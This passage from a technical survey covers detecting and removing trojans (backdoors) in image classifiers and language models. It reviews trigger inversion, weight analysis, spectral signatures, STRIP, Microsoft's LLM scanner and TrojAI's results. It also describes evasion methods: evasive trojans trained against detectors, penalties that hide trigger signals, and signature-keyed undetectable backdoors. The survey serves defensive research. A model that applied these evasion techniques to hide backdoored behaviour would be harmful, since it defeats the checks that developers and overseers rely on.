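Feature-space triggers cause a similar problem. An attacker might restyle a photograph to look as if it was taken at sunset. The change to each pixel depends on the original image, so no fixed pattern can reproduce it. Wang, Mei and colleagues point out that earlier inversion methods miss these trojans because those methods assume a static pattern in the image. They observed that both patch triggers and style triggers correspond to hyperplanes (flat boundaries) in the space of feature vectors, so their own search constrains the features.

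An attacker can also exploit the median by planting several trojans. Suppose four of the ten classes in the example need masks of size 20 and the rest need 95, 100, 105, 110, 120 and 140. The median is still 97.5, but the MAD rises to 32.5, and each trojaned class scores only 1.6. If the fourth class were clean and needed a mask of size 90, each of the three trojaned classes would score 3.0. Wang, Yao and colleagues found the same limit in a ten-class digit recogniser, where they could detect up to three trojaned classes.

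Finally, a trigger may work on only one class of input, making the model label cars as birds without affecting trucks or cats. A search over all images then finds no small pattern that moves them all to the target class. The defender can search each pair of original and target classes separately, which detected a trojan of this kind in a digit recogniser. For ten classes, this takes 90 searches instead of ten.

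These explanations don't cover every miss. BadBone used a small white square, and Neural Cleanse still rated its models clean.

### Learning from examples of trojaned models

A defender who doesn't know in advance what a trojan looks like can try to learn it from examples. Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), a 2021 method, does this in three steps.

1. The defender trains many small models, some clean and some with randomly chosen trojans.
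2. The defender submits the same set of query images to every model and records the answers.
3. A second network, the meta-classifier, learns to tell the trojaned models from the clean ones by their answers. Training also adjusts the query images to make the two groups easier to separate.

To test a suspect model, the defender submits the finished queries to it and passes its outputs to the meta-classifier, which returns a score. Because MNTD needs only these outputs, it can test a model that is accessible only through a hosted service. Other methods train the classifier on model weights, or on statistics computed from them, which is weight analysis in the strict sense.

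Some weight analysis needs no example models at all. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) describes a test of the final layer, based on the hypothesis that a trojan makes the weights for its target class stand out. It applies Dixon's Q-test, an old method for finding a single outlier in a small sample:

Q = (gap between the most extreme value and its neighbour) / (range of all the values)

Suppose the final-layer weights give each class one number, and nine of the ten numbers range from 0.01 to 0.05. If the tenth is 0.12, Q is 0.07/0.11, or about 0.64. For ten values, the test flags an outlier at the 95% confidence level when Q is above roughly 0.47. In an evaluation of more than 700 models, the test caught all the trojans on datasets common in this research. It assumes that one class stands out, which is not true of a trojan that spreads its effect over several classes or whose final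 layer looks ordinary.

A classifier trained on example models is less reliable when those examples differ from the suspect model. It can learn any difference between the trojaned and clean examples, whether or not that difference has to do with trojans. If the trojaned examples were trained for longer, for instance, the classifier might learn to detect long training. If they all had patch triggers, it might miss a trojan triggered by a colour filter. A new network design usually requires a new collection of examples, because its weights differ in number and arrangement. MNTD's results on BadBone also varied across network designs.

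Trojans are harder to detect in language models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reviews work on detecting poisoned adapters. One detector needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. In another study, the AUC fell from 1.00 on 1.5-billion-parameter models to 0.65 on 7-billion-parameter models, and cut-offs set for one model did not transfer to others.

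### Evasive trojans

Evasive trojans are trained with a loss term that keeps the model looking normal. Ordinary trojan training has no such term, so any resemblance to a clean model is accidental. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues made evasive trojans for a 2022 competition, which they describe in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2023). They fine-tuned a clean network to respond to the trigger, with penalties for departing from the statistics of clean networks. They also trained it to behave normally on inputs with a wrong trigger, which removes accidental triggers that a search might find.

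Some competitors then tried to make trojans even harder to detect while keeping attack success above 97%, and others tried to build better detectors. The table gives the highest AUC any detector reached.

| Trojaned networks | Existing detectors | New detectors from the competition |
|---|---|---|
| Standard trojans, digits | 0.941 | Not tested |
| Organisers' evasive trojans, digits | 0.739 | Not tested |
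| Best evasive entry, digits | 0.493 | Not tested |
| Organisers' evasive trojans, four image datasets | 0.737 | 0.9998 |
| Second-best evasive entry, digits | 0.603 | 1.000 |

The existing detectors in the first three rows were MNTD and two simple tests, one based on accuracy and one on how the network reacts to wrong triggers. In the last two rows, they were Neural Cleanse, MNTD and ABS. Even MNTD, which the organisers trained on the competitors' own trojaned networks, did no better than guessing against the top evasive entries.

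The new detectors succeeded by examining the weights. One team computed simple summary statistics for each layer and trained a small model on them. Another trained a classifier directly on the parameters. The evasive networks evidently matched clean ones in the ways existing detectors measured, but not in others.

But the near-perfect scores came under favourable conditions. Competitors trained their detectors on labelled collections of clean and trojaned networks, which a defender facing an unfamiliar attack would not have. The networks were small image classifiers, and the final round used only digit recognisers. Locating the trigger was much harder than detecting the trojan. In a separate track, the winning team identified the target class correctly 98.6% of the time, but its guesses at the trigger's position overlapped the true patch by only 28.4%.

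*Game of Trojans* (Sahabandu et al., 2024) tests an attacker who repeatedly retrains the trojaned model to evade a detector, while the defender recalibrates the detector in response. The attacker evaded MNTD, Neural Cleanse, STRIP and TABOR (another inversion method) on four datasets. All four detectors rely on a model's outputs, whereas the winning detectors in the competition used its weights. A defender may therefore gain more from measuring something new than from retuning a detector the attacker already knows.

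### Looking for two groups in the training data

An owner who has the training data can search it for poisoned examples. If someone has added striped cars labelled "bird", the model may recognise real birds by their wings and beaks but the cars by their stripes. The examples labelled "bird" may then form two groups of feature vectors.

Activation clustering, from 2018, checks each class for such a split. It collects the feature vectors of all training examples with that label, compresses them to a few dimensions and divides them into two clusters. A clean class tends to split into clusters of similar size. If one cluster is much smaller and clearly separate, the owner inspects it for poisoned examples.

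Spectral signatures, which Tran, Li and Madry proposed in the same year, gives every example a score. The method finds the direction v along which a class's feature vectors vary most, and computes

score(x) = ((φ(x) − μ) · v)²

where φ(x) is the feature vector of example x and μ is the average for its class. The owner removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the model.

This works only if the poison causes more variation than anything else in the class. Suppose 100 examples are labeled "bird", but ten of them are striped cars. Real birds vary most between flying and perching, and the variance in that direction is 2. In the direction that separates cars from birds, each group has a variance of 1. If the average car is 5 units from the average bird, the gap adds 0.9 × 0.1 × 5² = 2.25, for a total of 3.25. That exceeds 2, so the method picks the right direction and removes the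 cars. If the attacker reduces the gap to 2 units, it adds only 0.36, for a total of 1.36. That is less than 2, so the method picks the direction between flying and perching and removes birds in unusual poses.

*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi et al., 2023) showed that an attacker can make a model's internal representations of poisoned and clean examples harder to separate. One method is to leave the correct labels on some of the images that contain the trigger. The trigger alone then no longer predicts the target class, so the model has to combine it with other features, which brings the representations of poisoned examples closer to those of clean ones. The paper's attacks bypassed existing defences that rely on separation, with a high success rate and almost no loss of accuracy on clean images.

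Triggered prompts can still be easy to separate from others when an attacker has made no effort to hide the difference. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into simpler features, and some of these features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But the researchers already knew which prompts contained the trigger. The features that detected the trigger also did not always control the language switch, so turning one off might not disable the trojan.

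*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) studied models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. Adding the trigger to a harmful request moved the model's internal representation of it closer to those of harmless requests. A monitor that relies on the difference between these representations could therefore miss harmful requests that contain the trigger.

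### Testing inputs while the model is in use

STRIP, published in 2019, tests each input as it arrives. The defender overlays other photographs on it, one at a time, and runs each mixture through the model. An ordinary picture of a car mixed with a dog, a ship or a frog should get varied answers. If the picture contains a patch that makes the model answer "bird", the model may still answer "bird" for every mixture.

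The method measures this variation by entropy,

H = −Σ p × log₂ p, summing over the classes

where p is the probability the model gives to a class, and averages the result over the mixtures. If the model gives ten classes equal probability, H is 3.3 bits. If it gives "bird" 97% and divides the rest evenly, H is 0.3 bits. The defender measures H on clean inputs, chooses an acceptable rate of false alarms and rejects inputs that fall below the corresponding cut-off.

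STRIP assumes that the trigger survives the overlay and works regardless of what else is in the picture. A faint pattern may not survive, and a trigger that works only on cars may stop working when an image of a dog is overlaid on the car. Hijacked models, such as those of Shi and colleagues, also violate this assumption because their outputs are supposed to vary with the hidden input. Even when STRIP works, it gives no warning until someone submits an input with the trigger.

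### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Neural Cleanse can search one class at a time because a classifier has a fixed list of answers. A language model can produce almost any text, and its trigger can be any sequence of tokens. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10²² five-token triggers.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that avoids most of this search by extracting poisoned training data from the model. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the researchers found that trojaned models reproduced poisoned examples more readily than clean examples. The scanner needs only the model's files and works in four steps.

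1. It gives the model nothing but the marker that opens a user's turn, so the model writes a user's message itself. It repeats this with 510 combinations of sampling settings.
2. It groups the outputs by the character sequences they share and extracts strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts those strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, places each in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.
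4. It tests the ten most suspicious candidates to see whether any of them changes the model's answers substantially.

On average, 42% to 95% of the outputs from the first step contained the trigger, depending on the model and the trojan. The third step combines three signals into one loss:

L = γ × L_attn + δ × L_ent + ζ × L_div

L_attn is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. It is low for a trigger because the model processes the trigger largely separately from the rest of the prompt. L_ent is the entropy of the model's next-token predictions, which falls when the trigger forces a fixed response. L_div measures how likely the model is to still give its usual answer when the candidate is placed before the prompt, and it falls when the candidate changes the answer. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each term contributes to the total, and the candidates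 with the lowest totals go on to the fourth step.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, gives a different list: the attention pattern, the leaked training data and the fuzziness of triggers. It describes all three as loss functions, which the paper does not. In the paper, the scanner gets its candidates from leaked data, and fuzziness means it can succeed with only part of a trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token of the five-token trigger set off the trojan about half the time. The *Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* study also found that words other than the original trigger could activate trojans in language models.

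Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 trojaned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had trained themselves and two of which they had downloaded. In 41 models, the trigger produced a fixed hostile sentence. The scanner ran each model on 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without a candidate trigger. If the candidate made the answers much more alike, the scanner reported a trojan. It detected 36 of the 41.

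In the other six models, the trigger led the model to write insecure code. The scanner reported a trojan if a candidate at least doubled the rate of vulnerabilities, and it found five of the six. The paper lists one of these five as writing insecure code 85.8% of the time without the trigger, which is probably a misprint because a rate that high could not double.

None of the 13 clean models set off a false alarm, although one came close when the candidate "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a one in 18 chance of flagging none of the 13. The paper reports this test only for fixed responses and gives no false alarm rate for the insecure-code check.

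### What the scanner can miss

Five fixed-response trojans were missed. Three of them were missed in the third step, where fragments of the attacker's hostile sentence scored as more suspicious than the trigger. In the other two, and in the one missed insecure-code model, the trigger was never on the list of candidates.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner requires no knowledge of the hidden behaviour. The search for candidates requires almost none, but the last step tests for two specific behaviours, repeated answers and insecure code. A trigger that made a model recommend a certain company in varied wording might evade both checks. The researchers also weighted the three signals differently for the two kinds of trojan, and took the coding prompts from the dataset they had used to build the trojaned models. A defender with an unknown model would have to choose the weights and prompts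 without knowing the kind of trojan or the dataset used to build it.

The scanner still did better than two earlier methods in the same tests. It found 83% of the trojaned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 77% for BAIT, which searches for the attacker's output, and 42% for ICLScan. ICLScan did worse even when the researchers supplied it with the hidden behaviour.

Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works only on models whose files are available, works best on trojans that produce a fixed response, and may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. The company has not tried it on models that handle images or sound. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could reduce the fuzziness with further training.

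The scanner also assumes that the trigger is a particular string and that the model has memorised it, but neither is always true. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) concerns trojans activated by who is speaking, and cites others triggered by fine-tuning the model or by a set of short strings scattered through a conversation. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested the memorisation assumption on a trojan they had made and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples. This casts doubt on the scanner's first step but does not show how often the whole scanner would fail. They also report that their detection method can strengthen the evidence of memorisation, so a defender could combine it with the scanner.

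Searching for a trigger's meaning has also proved difficult. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from the known hidden behaviour and tried to recover triggers such as "the year is 2028". They succeeded with toy trojans but failed in more realistic settings.

### Comparing a suspect with a trusted model

A defender who has a clean model related to the suspect one can compare the two. This is often possible with language models, since many are fine-tuned versions of public ones.

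Khilar does this without running the suspect. The method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw measurements are of little use, because all fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. Two unrelated clean models ranked the vocabulary very similarly, with a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore calculates

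z = (suspect's score − average score of clean models) / (standard deviation among clean models)

for each token, using a few clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the highest-ranked of 49,152 tokens was "ledger".

The top token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary trojaned models from two families. These models had well under a billion parameters, and the task was artificial. The method failed when an attacker added its statistic to the training loss as a penalty. In all eight models trained this way, the top token no longer belonged to the trigger, while the trojan still worked every time and clean accuracy was unchanged. The trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places Khilar measured, but other tokens had higher scores elsewhere. A better way of combining the measurements might recover the trigger, but an attacker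 could then train against that too.

Haselhorst and colleagues compare the two models' internal activations instead. They fine-tune a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the fine-tuned model learns the suspect's normal behaviour without the trojan. The defender then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and looks for topics where their activations differ most.

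The differences extend to topics near the trigger, which helps a defender who doesn't know what the trigger is. One trojan the researchers built responds to people expressing obsession with Harry Potter, and prompts that merely mentioned the books ranked first among 518 groups. All eight trojaned models tested, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters, reacted much more strongly to their triggers than to ordinary prompts. However, the researchers had deliberately included some groups close to the triggers. The method would not lead a defender to a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because such a string has no neighbouring topics.

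The researchers also tested an attacker who trains the suspect model to keep its activations close to those of the public model. This pushed the Harry Potter group down the ranking but made the trojan work less often. With one penalty on differences in activations, the group fell to 31st place and the trojan worked 48% of the time. With a stronger penalty, the group fell to 86th place and the trojan worked 13% of the time.

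Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker cannot hide the signal without sacrificing the trojan. That is true if the attacker needs the trojan to work every time. But an attacker who can try repeatedly might accept one that works half the time, and a defender who read only the ten highest-ranked groups would miss it. Khilar's attacker did not face this trade-off, perhaps because suppressing one statistic in some of the weights constrains a model less than matching another model's activations in every layer. The test of activation matching covered only one trojan, so it is not clear how general the trade-off is.

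## How well detection and removal did in the TrojAI programme

Researchers usually test a trojan detector on trojans they planted themselves. In TrojAI, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020, the standards institute NIST and its partners instead made the trojaned models, and competing teams wrote detectors for models they had never seen. The programme produced 19,264 models, about half of them trojaned, and is the largest test of trojan detectors so far.

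### Hidden models and successive rounds

For each detection round, the organisers trained a collection of clean and trojaned models and usually split it into three sets. They released the first, with labels, so that teams could develop their detectors. They kept the second hidden on NIST's machines, where a team could submit a detector about every 12 hours and see its score. They used the third, also hidden, to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the second through repeated submissions. Detectors ran unattended and without an internet connection, so nobody could examine a suspicious model by hand.

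The first rounds used image classifiers for traffic signs, with a coloured polygon as the trigger. Some triggers worked only on one kind of sign, in one position or in one colour, and others were filters that tinted the whole picture. Later rounds used other kinds of model. One trojaned object detector failed to detect a zebra with a patch on it. An agent that had learned to cross a grid without touching lava walked into the lava after seeing five lava squares in the shape of a cross. The cybersecurity rounds included models that sort PDF files, Android apps and network traffic into harmless and malicious.

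The programme covered these areas unevenly. Image classifiers and smaller text models each made up more than a third of the collection, but only 194 models, about 1% of the total, were large language models, the largest with 9 billion parameters. The organisers released fewer training examples as the programme went on, to encourage detectors that didn't depend on them. Teams had 1,000 labelled models to learn from in June 2020 but only 12 in the first language-model round, in April 2024.

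### The scores

Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. Weight analysis was faster and did best on small models when teams had similar models for comparison. The table gives the best AUC any team reached with trigger inversion in six of the rounds.

| Round | What the models did | Hidden test models | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
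| June 2020 | Classified images | 100 | 0.91 |
| March 2021 | Judged whether text was positive or negative | 504 | 0.95 |
| August 2022 | Located objects in images | 144 | 0.96 |
| August 2023 | Crossed a grid with randomly placed lava | 296 | 1.00 |
| February 2024 | Classified network traffic | 48 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Generated text | 12 | 1.00 |

These figures somewhat overstate how well the method did. They come from a list of 17 rounds that Reese and colleagues present as its successes, and they are the best results in each round. In the February 2021 image round, for example, one team's version reached 0.93 and another's only 0.61.

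How the organisers made the models also affected which detectors did well. When they trained models from scratch, each started from different random weights, so clean models differed greatly from one another and a trojan was hard to find in the weights. The weights changed little when they instead fine-tuned copies of one public model, so a detector could look for unusual differences from the original. A high score for weight analysis may depend on having that original to compare with.

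The August 2022 object-detection round also limited detectors to ten minutes per model. Older scanners such as Neural Cleanse and ABS needed 50 hours on average, because an object detector makes many predictions for each picture and the search has to consider all of them. The Purdue University team cut its scanner's time to a few hundred seconds by searching only the most promising combinations.

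### From a perfect score to near guessing on language models

The perfect score in April 2024 is weaker evidence than it looks because the test set had only 12 models. If half were trojaned, a detector with normally distributed scores and a true AUC of 0.95 would still rank all 12 perfectly about 40% of the time.

The trojans in that round were also easy to find. Each had a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed response, and the models had almost memorised both. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer". When a prompt ended in "mercury", the trojaned model would supply the other two words, which an ordinary model would rarely do. BAIT, one of the detectors with a perfect score, exploits the memorised response. It tries each word in the vocabulary as a possible first word of the attacker's text and checks whether the model then continues with near certainty, whatever the prompt.

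The organisers then developed trojans that changed the meaning of an answer but did not specify its exact wording. One made the model answer a question correctly and then advertise a fictional product related to the question. The models generated advertisements that were not in their training data, so there was no single text to search for.

The next detection round, in October 2024, used models that NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* describes as instruction fine-tuned. No detector reached an AUC of 0.6 on the 136 hidden test models. The new kind of trojan probably explains much of the drop. A shortage of examples is a less likely cause, since teams had almost as many labelled models in October (11) as in April (12). Microsoft's scanner did better, but mostly on trojans with a fixed response, as in the April round.

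### Trojans that work only some of the time

TrojAI's official test sets contained only reliable trojans. Programme manager Kristopher Reese told AFCEA, a US defence and intelligence association, that attacks on some of the models succeeded an estimated 90–95% of the time. An attacker may not need such a high success rate, because a trojan that works one time in five is still useful if the attacker can try repeatedly or if many people use the model.

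Part of the evaluation team tested detectors on models that had failed to qualify for two of the rounds, to find out whether the detectors would catch less reliable trojans. In the August 2023 question-answering round, a trojan had to score above 0.75 on F1, a measure of how closely the model's answers matched the attacker's. Most of the rejected trojans scored between 0.1 and 0.4. Detectors did almost as well on these models as on the official ones, with a median fall in AUC of less than 0.05.

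The result was different for language models. From the April 2024 round, the evaluation team selected 12 models in which every trojan worked less than 95% of the time, and ran the four detectors that had scored 1.00 on the official test. Their AUCs on these models varied widely, and the lowest was close to chance.

With so few models, a few changes in the ranking can change the AUC substantially, so the size of the drop is uncertain. A less reliable trojan would plausibly be harder for a detector such as BAIT to find, because BAIT looks for near certainty in the model's output and such a trojan produces less of it. But Reese and colleagues did not test that explanation. The two experiments also used different measures of success, so they don't establish a general level of trojan reliability below which detectors fail.

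### Detectors fitted to one round

A detector can score well by learning how one round's organisers trained their models. The evaluation team checked for this by running detectors from three image-classification rounds, held between August 2020 and February 2021, on models from the other rounds. One team's December 2020 detectors did well on that round's models but poorly on those from the rounds before and after, even though all three rounds used the same basic task. Another team's detectors transferred better with each round, which suggests that experience with more kinds of trojan helped.

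Teams also overfitted their detectors to the labelled examples. In the February 2021 round, one team's early submissions scored very well on the released models and poorly on both hidden sets. Its next submission improved on the hidden sets but did worse on the released models. Scores on the two hidden sets were similar in the cases examined, so teams do not seem to have exploited their repeated access to the test server.

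Over many rounds, detection accuracy also varied with training details unrelated to trojans, such as the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes through the data. In a 2024 round with agents that had to remember an object and find it again, the 17 best detectors classified models correctly 95% of the time when the agent was less successful at its ordinary task, but 85% when it was more successful. Twelve of the 17 missed one trojaned agent whose trigger was a pattern of coloured walls.

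The general approach often carried over from images to text, or from text to agents, but Reese and colleagues report that each new domain required significant work from the teams, beyond retraining. An organisation that wants to check a new kind of model therefore can't assume that a detector that scored well elsewhere will work on it.

Combining detectors was of limited help. The evaluation team trained two types of combined detector on the teams' test scores and compared each one's error, measured by cross-entropy, on the two hidden sets. The error differed between the sets by an average of 13% for the best individual detectors, but by 60% for the more complex type of combination. In a separate experiment, combinations of several teams' detectors did better than combinations of one team's.

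### Clean models with natural trojans

Some false alarms may come from real weaknesses in clean models, which Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. For example, a model trained on aerial photographs in which sports pitches appear mostly beside schools may label a military base with a football pitch as a school. Nobody planted that association, but someone who knew about it could build a pitch to disguise a base.

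To find likely cases, the evaluation team listed the clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had misclassified. Over 12 rounds, the list included 126 of 1,730 clean models, or about 7%, and the share ranged from 1% to 14% in individual rounds. In the March 2021 text round, half of the 36 listed models had been trained on the same collection of Amazon grocery reviews, one of 11 collections in use.

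In several rounds, the clean models on the list had also received stronger adversarial training than other clean models, even though the organisers used this training partly to make clean models easier to tell from trojaned ones. This is only a correlation, and many clean models with the same training caused no trouble.

The evaluation team then tested whether clean models contained usable triggers. For each image classifier it took from the September 2022 round, it optimised a patch to cause as many mistakes as possible. Clean and trojaned models were about equally vulnerable, except where the search had rediscovered a planted trigger. Planted triggers were much more reliable than patches that exploited natural weaknesses, and the team concluded that these weaknesses did not appear to have distorted the competition's scores.

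That conclusion is hard to extend to other rounds. Only one of the 108 clean models in the September 2022 round fooled most of the detectors, so there were hardly any false alarms that natural trojans could have caused. A better test would use models that caused false alarms, such as those trained on grocery reviews. There is even less evidence for language models, because the programme's chapter on their natural trojans examined only planted trojans.

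### What a small false alarm rate does in practice

Trojans are presumably much rarer in real collections of models than in TrojAI's. Suppose an organisation has 100,000 models, of which one in 1,000 is trojaned, and scans them with a detector that catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones.

| | Models | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trojaned | 100 | 90 |
| Clean | 99,900 | 4,995 |
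| Total | 100,000 | 5,085 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms (less than 2%) are correct. The example is generous because, if scores are normally distributed, a detector this good has an AUC of about 0.98, higher than the best image, text-classification and object-detection scores in the table of rounds.

A second detector with the same error rates would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. It would confirm 81 of the 90 correct alarms and only about 250 of the 4,995 false ones, so about a quarter of the remaining alarms would be correct. But TrojAI's detectors often made the same mistakes, as the 126 clean models show, so adding a similar detector would remove fewer false alarms than this calculation suggests.

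### Linear probes need a known trigger

The evaluation team also asked whether a trojan is visible in a language model's internal activity while it operates. It used linear probes, which are among the simplest tools for this. To build one, the researchers run prompts with and without the trigger through the model and record the list of numbers, h, that a given layer produces at the end of each prompt. They then compute

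v = (average h when the trojan is active) − (average h when it is not)

and score a new prompt by v·h. A high score means that the model's internal state resembles the one it has when the trojan is active.

The team built probes for every trojan in 40 models made for the April 2024 round and took the AUC of the best layer's probe for each trojan. These AUCs averaged 0.998 when the organisers had trained the model to give the attacker's response immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text. Performance levelled off after about the fourth of the models' 32 layers, so the signal appears early. The averages are slightly optimistic because the team chose the best layer by its score on the test prompts.

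The results can't be compared with those of the competition's detectors. The researchers needed labelled examples containing the trigger to build a probe, so they had to know the trigger already. Also, the probe classifies prompts, while a TrojAI detector has to decide whether a model contains a trojan. A probe might help an owner who has already found a trigger and wants to block it.

The evaluation team had less success with sparse autoencoders, which don't need labelled examples. It trained them on a question-answering model whose trojan was triggered by the word "playfully". Some of the features matched recognisable ideas such as quantity and music, but the team could not show that any belonged to the trojan.

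### How defenders try to remove a trojan

Large models are too expensive to discard every time a detector flags one, so the programme's second phase, which began in 2022, also covered removing trojans. Most of the removal methods change the model's weights.

- **Pruning** deletes neurons that respond to the trigger but contribute little to ordinary answers. It works best when the trojan and the original task use different neurons.
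- **Fine-tuning** continues training on clean data in the hope of overwriting the trojan. If trigger inversion has recovered the trigger, the defender can add it to correctly labelled examples and train the model to ignore it. One TrojAI team cut attack success from 98.7% to 5.8% in this way on text models.
- **Distillation** trains a new model to imitate the suspect one on clean inputs. Since those inputs don't set off the trojan, the new model has little opportunity to learn it. Reese told AFCEA that this was a fairly reliable way to remove "some of the triggers".
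- **Selective Amnesia** first retrains the model on clean examples with random labels, so that it forgets both the original task and the trojan. It then teaches the original task again from a small set of correctly labelled examples.

Other methods leave the weights unchanged and act while the model is in use. They may reject inputs that seem to contain a trigger, or blur images to destroy any trigger.

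### Measuring removal

A defender can remove any trojan by ruining the model, so TrojAI scored removal with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (A₀ − A₁)/A₀ × C₁/C₀

A₀ and A₁ are the attack success rates before and after treatment, and C₀ and C₁ are the clean accuracies. Suppose a treatment lowers attack success from 95% to 19% and clean accuracy from 90% to 81%. It cuts attack success by 80% and keeps 90% of the clean accuracy, so its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For clean models, the first factor is set to 1, so the score depends only on how much accuracy is kept.

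Because fidelity is a product, very different outcomes can have the same score. A treatment scores 0.9 if it removes the trojan completely but lowers accuracy by a tenth, or if it preserves accuracy but leaves a tenth of the attack in place. The second outcome may be much worse for a safety-critical system.

In the June 2024 image round, the team led by SRI International, a research institute, trained a separate network to examine the suspect model's internal activations. One version rejected suspicious images, and the other corrected the activations so that the model would give the right answer. The table compares both versions with simple pruning.

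| Method | Attack success afterwards | Clean accuracy, trojaned models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting images | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 |

Reese and colleagues give the last score as 0.94 in their text but 0.97 in their table. The lower figure appears to be right. The other columns give 0.94 if attack success and accuracy were both close to 100% beforehand and half the models were trojaned, and the same calculation reproduces the scores for pruning and rejection. Averaging the two clean accuracies and ignoring the attacks that still succeed gives 0.97.

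Even with a result of 0.94, the trojan remains in the suspect model, because the method corrects activations and leaves the weights unchanged. Anyone who runs the model without the extra network also runs the trojan. The method also had favourable conditions, since the SRI team trained it on 288 similar image classifiers, half of them trojaned, and gave it 300 reference images. In a related test, using reference images from a different source raised attack success from 18% to 29%.

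### Why removal remains unsolved

Results on language models were much worse. NIST's *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024* lists two training models, 21 hidden test models and a limit of one hour's computing per model for this round. The round measured general ability, using the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU, instead of clean accuracy. The top fidelity was 0.52 in a snapshot of the leaderboard with entries up to late December 2024.

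That score is close to what a team would have got by leaving every model unchanged. The leaderboard's averages imply that 12 of the 21 models were trojaned and nine were clean. An unchanged clean model scores 1 and an unchanged trojaned model scores 0, so the average would have been 9/21, or about 0.43. The scores also imply that attack success was about 80% before removal, and the top entry reduced it to 66%. Another entry reduced it to 41%, but its models then answered only 25% of the MMLU questions correctly, the same as guessing among four options.

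Attack success can also be misleading when the trojan's response is text. The forum post *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* points out that a test for one exact response counts a model as cured if its trojaned refusal starts with "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry". The post is about models outside TrojAI that have fixed responses. TrojAI's advertising trojans have no fixed wording, so testing them requires judging whether an answer still contains the hidden behaviour.

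Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved scientific problem because treatment can weaken a trojan without giving the defender any assurance that the model is clean. TrojAI's organisers could measure how much of a trojan remained because they had planted the triggers. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure attack success before or after treatment, and so can't calculate fidelity for that model. Treating every model as a precaution can also reduce the accuracy of clean ones. In the June 2024 image round, pruning left the clean models with an accuracy of only 51%.

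## Proofs that some trojans cannot be detected

A future detector may catch a trojan that escapes every existing one. Cryptographers have therefore looked for proofs that cover all detectors, including those not yet invented. Several such proofs exist, but the ones that hold against a defender who can read every weight mostly apply to networks that few people use.

### What "undetectable" means

The first formal definition came from Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. It compares two training procedures. The honest one returns a model. The malicious one returns a model and a secret key, which the attacker can later use to turn an input into a nearby input that gets a different answer. A detector receives a model from one of the two procedures and has to say which. Its advantage is

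advantage = |P(it says "trojaned" for a trojaned model) − P(it says "trojaned" for an honest model)|

A detector that catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.8, while guessing has an advantage of 0.

The definition has a weaker version, in which the detector can only query the model (black-box), and a stronger one, in which it can read all the weights (white-box). Proofs also differ in how much computing power they allow the detector. A trojan is computationally undetectable if every efficient detector, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size, has a negligible advantage. It is statistically undetectable if even a detector with unlimited computing power has almost no advantage. The largest advantage such a detector can have equals the total variation distance between the distributions of honest and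 trojaned models. If the distance is 0.01, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of honest models can catch at most 6% of trojaned ones, and its AUC can't exceed about 0.51.

An earlier hardness argument falls short of this standard. *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks* (2020) describes TrojanNet, which hides a second network among the weights of a first. Rearranging the weights with a secret key recovers the hidden network. For one layer of a common image network, the number of possible arrangements has more than 152,000 digits. The paper shows that the detection problem is NP-complete, so if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no efficient method solves every case of it. But a defender only has to solve the cases that attackers produce, which may be much easier.

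### A signature as the trigger

Goldwasser and colleagues' construction for query access uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key that can sign any message and a public key that can check signatures but not forge them. The attacker treats each input as a message w, a bit y that encodes the answer the attacker wants, and a possible signature σ. The trojaned model runs a signature check beside the original model h:

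- if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), it returns the answer encoded by y
- otherwise, it returns h's answer

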